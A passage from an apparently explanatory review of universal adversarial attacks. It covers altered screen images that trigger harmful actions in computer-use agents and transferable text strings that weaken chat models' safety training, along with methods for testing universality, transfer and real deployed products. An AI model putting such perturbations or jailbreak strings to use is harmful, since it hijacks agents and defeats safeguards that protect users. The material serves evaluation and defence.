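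Computer-use agents operate a desktop by taking screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who control only part of the screen, such as the wallpaper or an image in a social media post. It reports that a single altered image can trigger harmful actions under user prompts and screen layouts that were not used to create it. Creating the image requires access to the model's weights. The perturbation must also survive resizing and leave unchanged the boxes that the agent's software draws around buttons and text.

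This attack is universal because it works across prompts and screens, not because the same noise works on any image. The claimed control is also stronger than VisInject's, since the agent has to produce an exact series of commands. One wrong command could stop the attack, so a test should count completed harmful actions separately from ordinary tasks that failed.

### Text and language models

Researchers have also found strings of text that work across many inputs. Parekh cites a 2019 result by Eric Wallace and others in which fixed trigger words led the language model GPT-2 to produce racist text. Liu and Lao describe later work by Andy Zou and others on strings that weaken the safety training of chat models and transfer from one model to another.

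Words are discrete, so the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets used for pixels have no direct equivalent in text. Researchers instead limit the length of the added text or the number of words they replace. HRA, for example, allows one word per caption. Even a small change can be conspicuous or alter a sentence's meaning, so a test should also check whether a person would notice it and whether the correct answer is still the same.

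To measure universality, the tester adds the same string to prompts not used in the search and counts how often the output meets the attacker's goal. For a classifier, that goal may be a changed label, but for a chat model, someone has to judge whether the string produced what the attacker wanted or only disrupted the reply. The tester also runs the prompts without the string as a baseline, and with a random string of equal length to check whether any strange text would have the same effect. Repeating the test on other models measures transfer.

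### Deployed systems

Nearly all of these measurements come from models the researchers ran themselves, often with full access to the weights. A deployed product may resize or compress the image, combine several models and filter the output. The attacker usually can't see these steps, and any of them can weaken a perturbation.

Liu and Lao tested the attack once on a commercial system, uploading their most successful picture, a screenshot of code with the web-address noise, to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The model remarked on distortions in the image and read the code correctly, but didn't mention the address. One failure is too little evidence for their conclusion that the attack doesn't work on deployed frontier systems, since even an attack that works half the time could easily fail once. They also didn't keep the transcript. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current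 products.

The attacks that could most plausibly reach a deployed system don't need to alter the user's own files. A patch can hang on a bus shelter, and a computer-use agent may come across an altered image while browsing. The published tests used a simulator for the patch and a search with full access to the model for the image. To estimate the risk to a particular product, a tester would need to send saved images or printed patches through the complete system, repeat each trial many times, and record both the failures and the cases where the attacker got the intended action.
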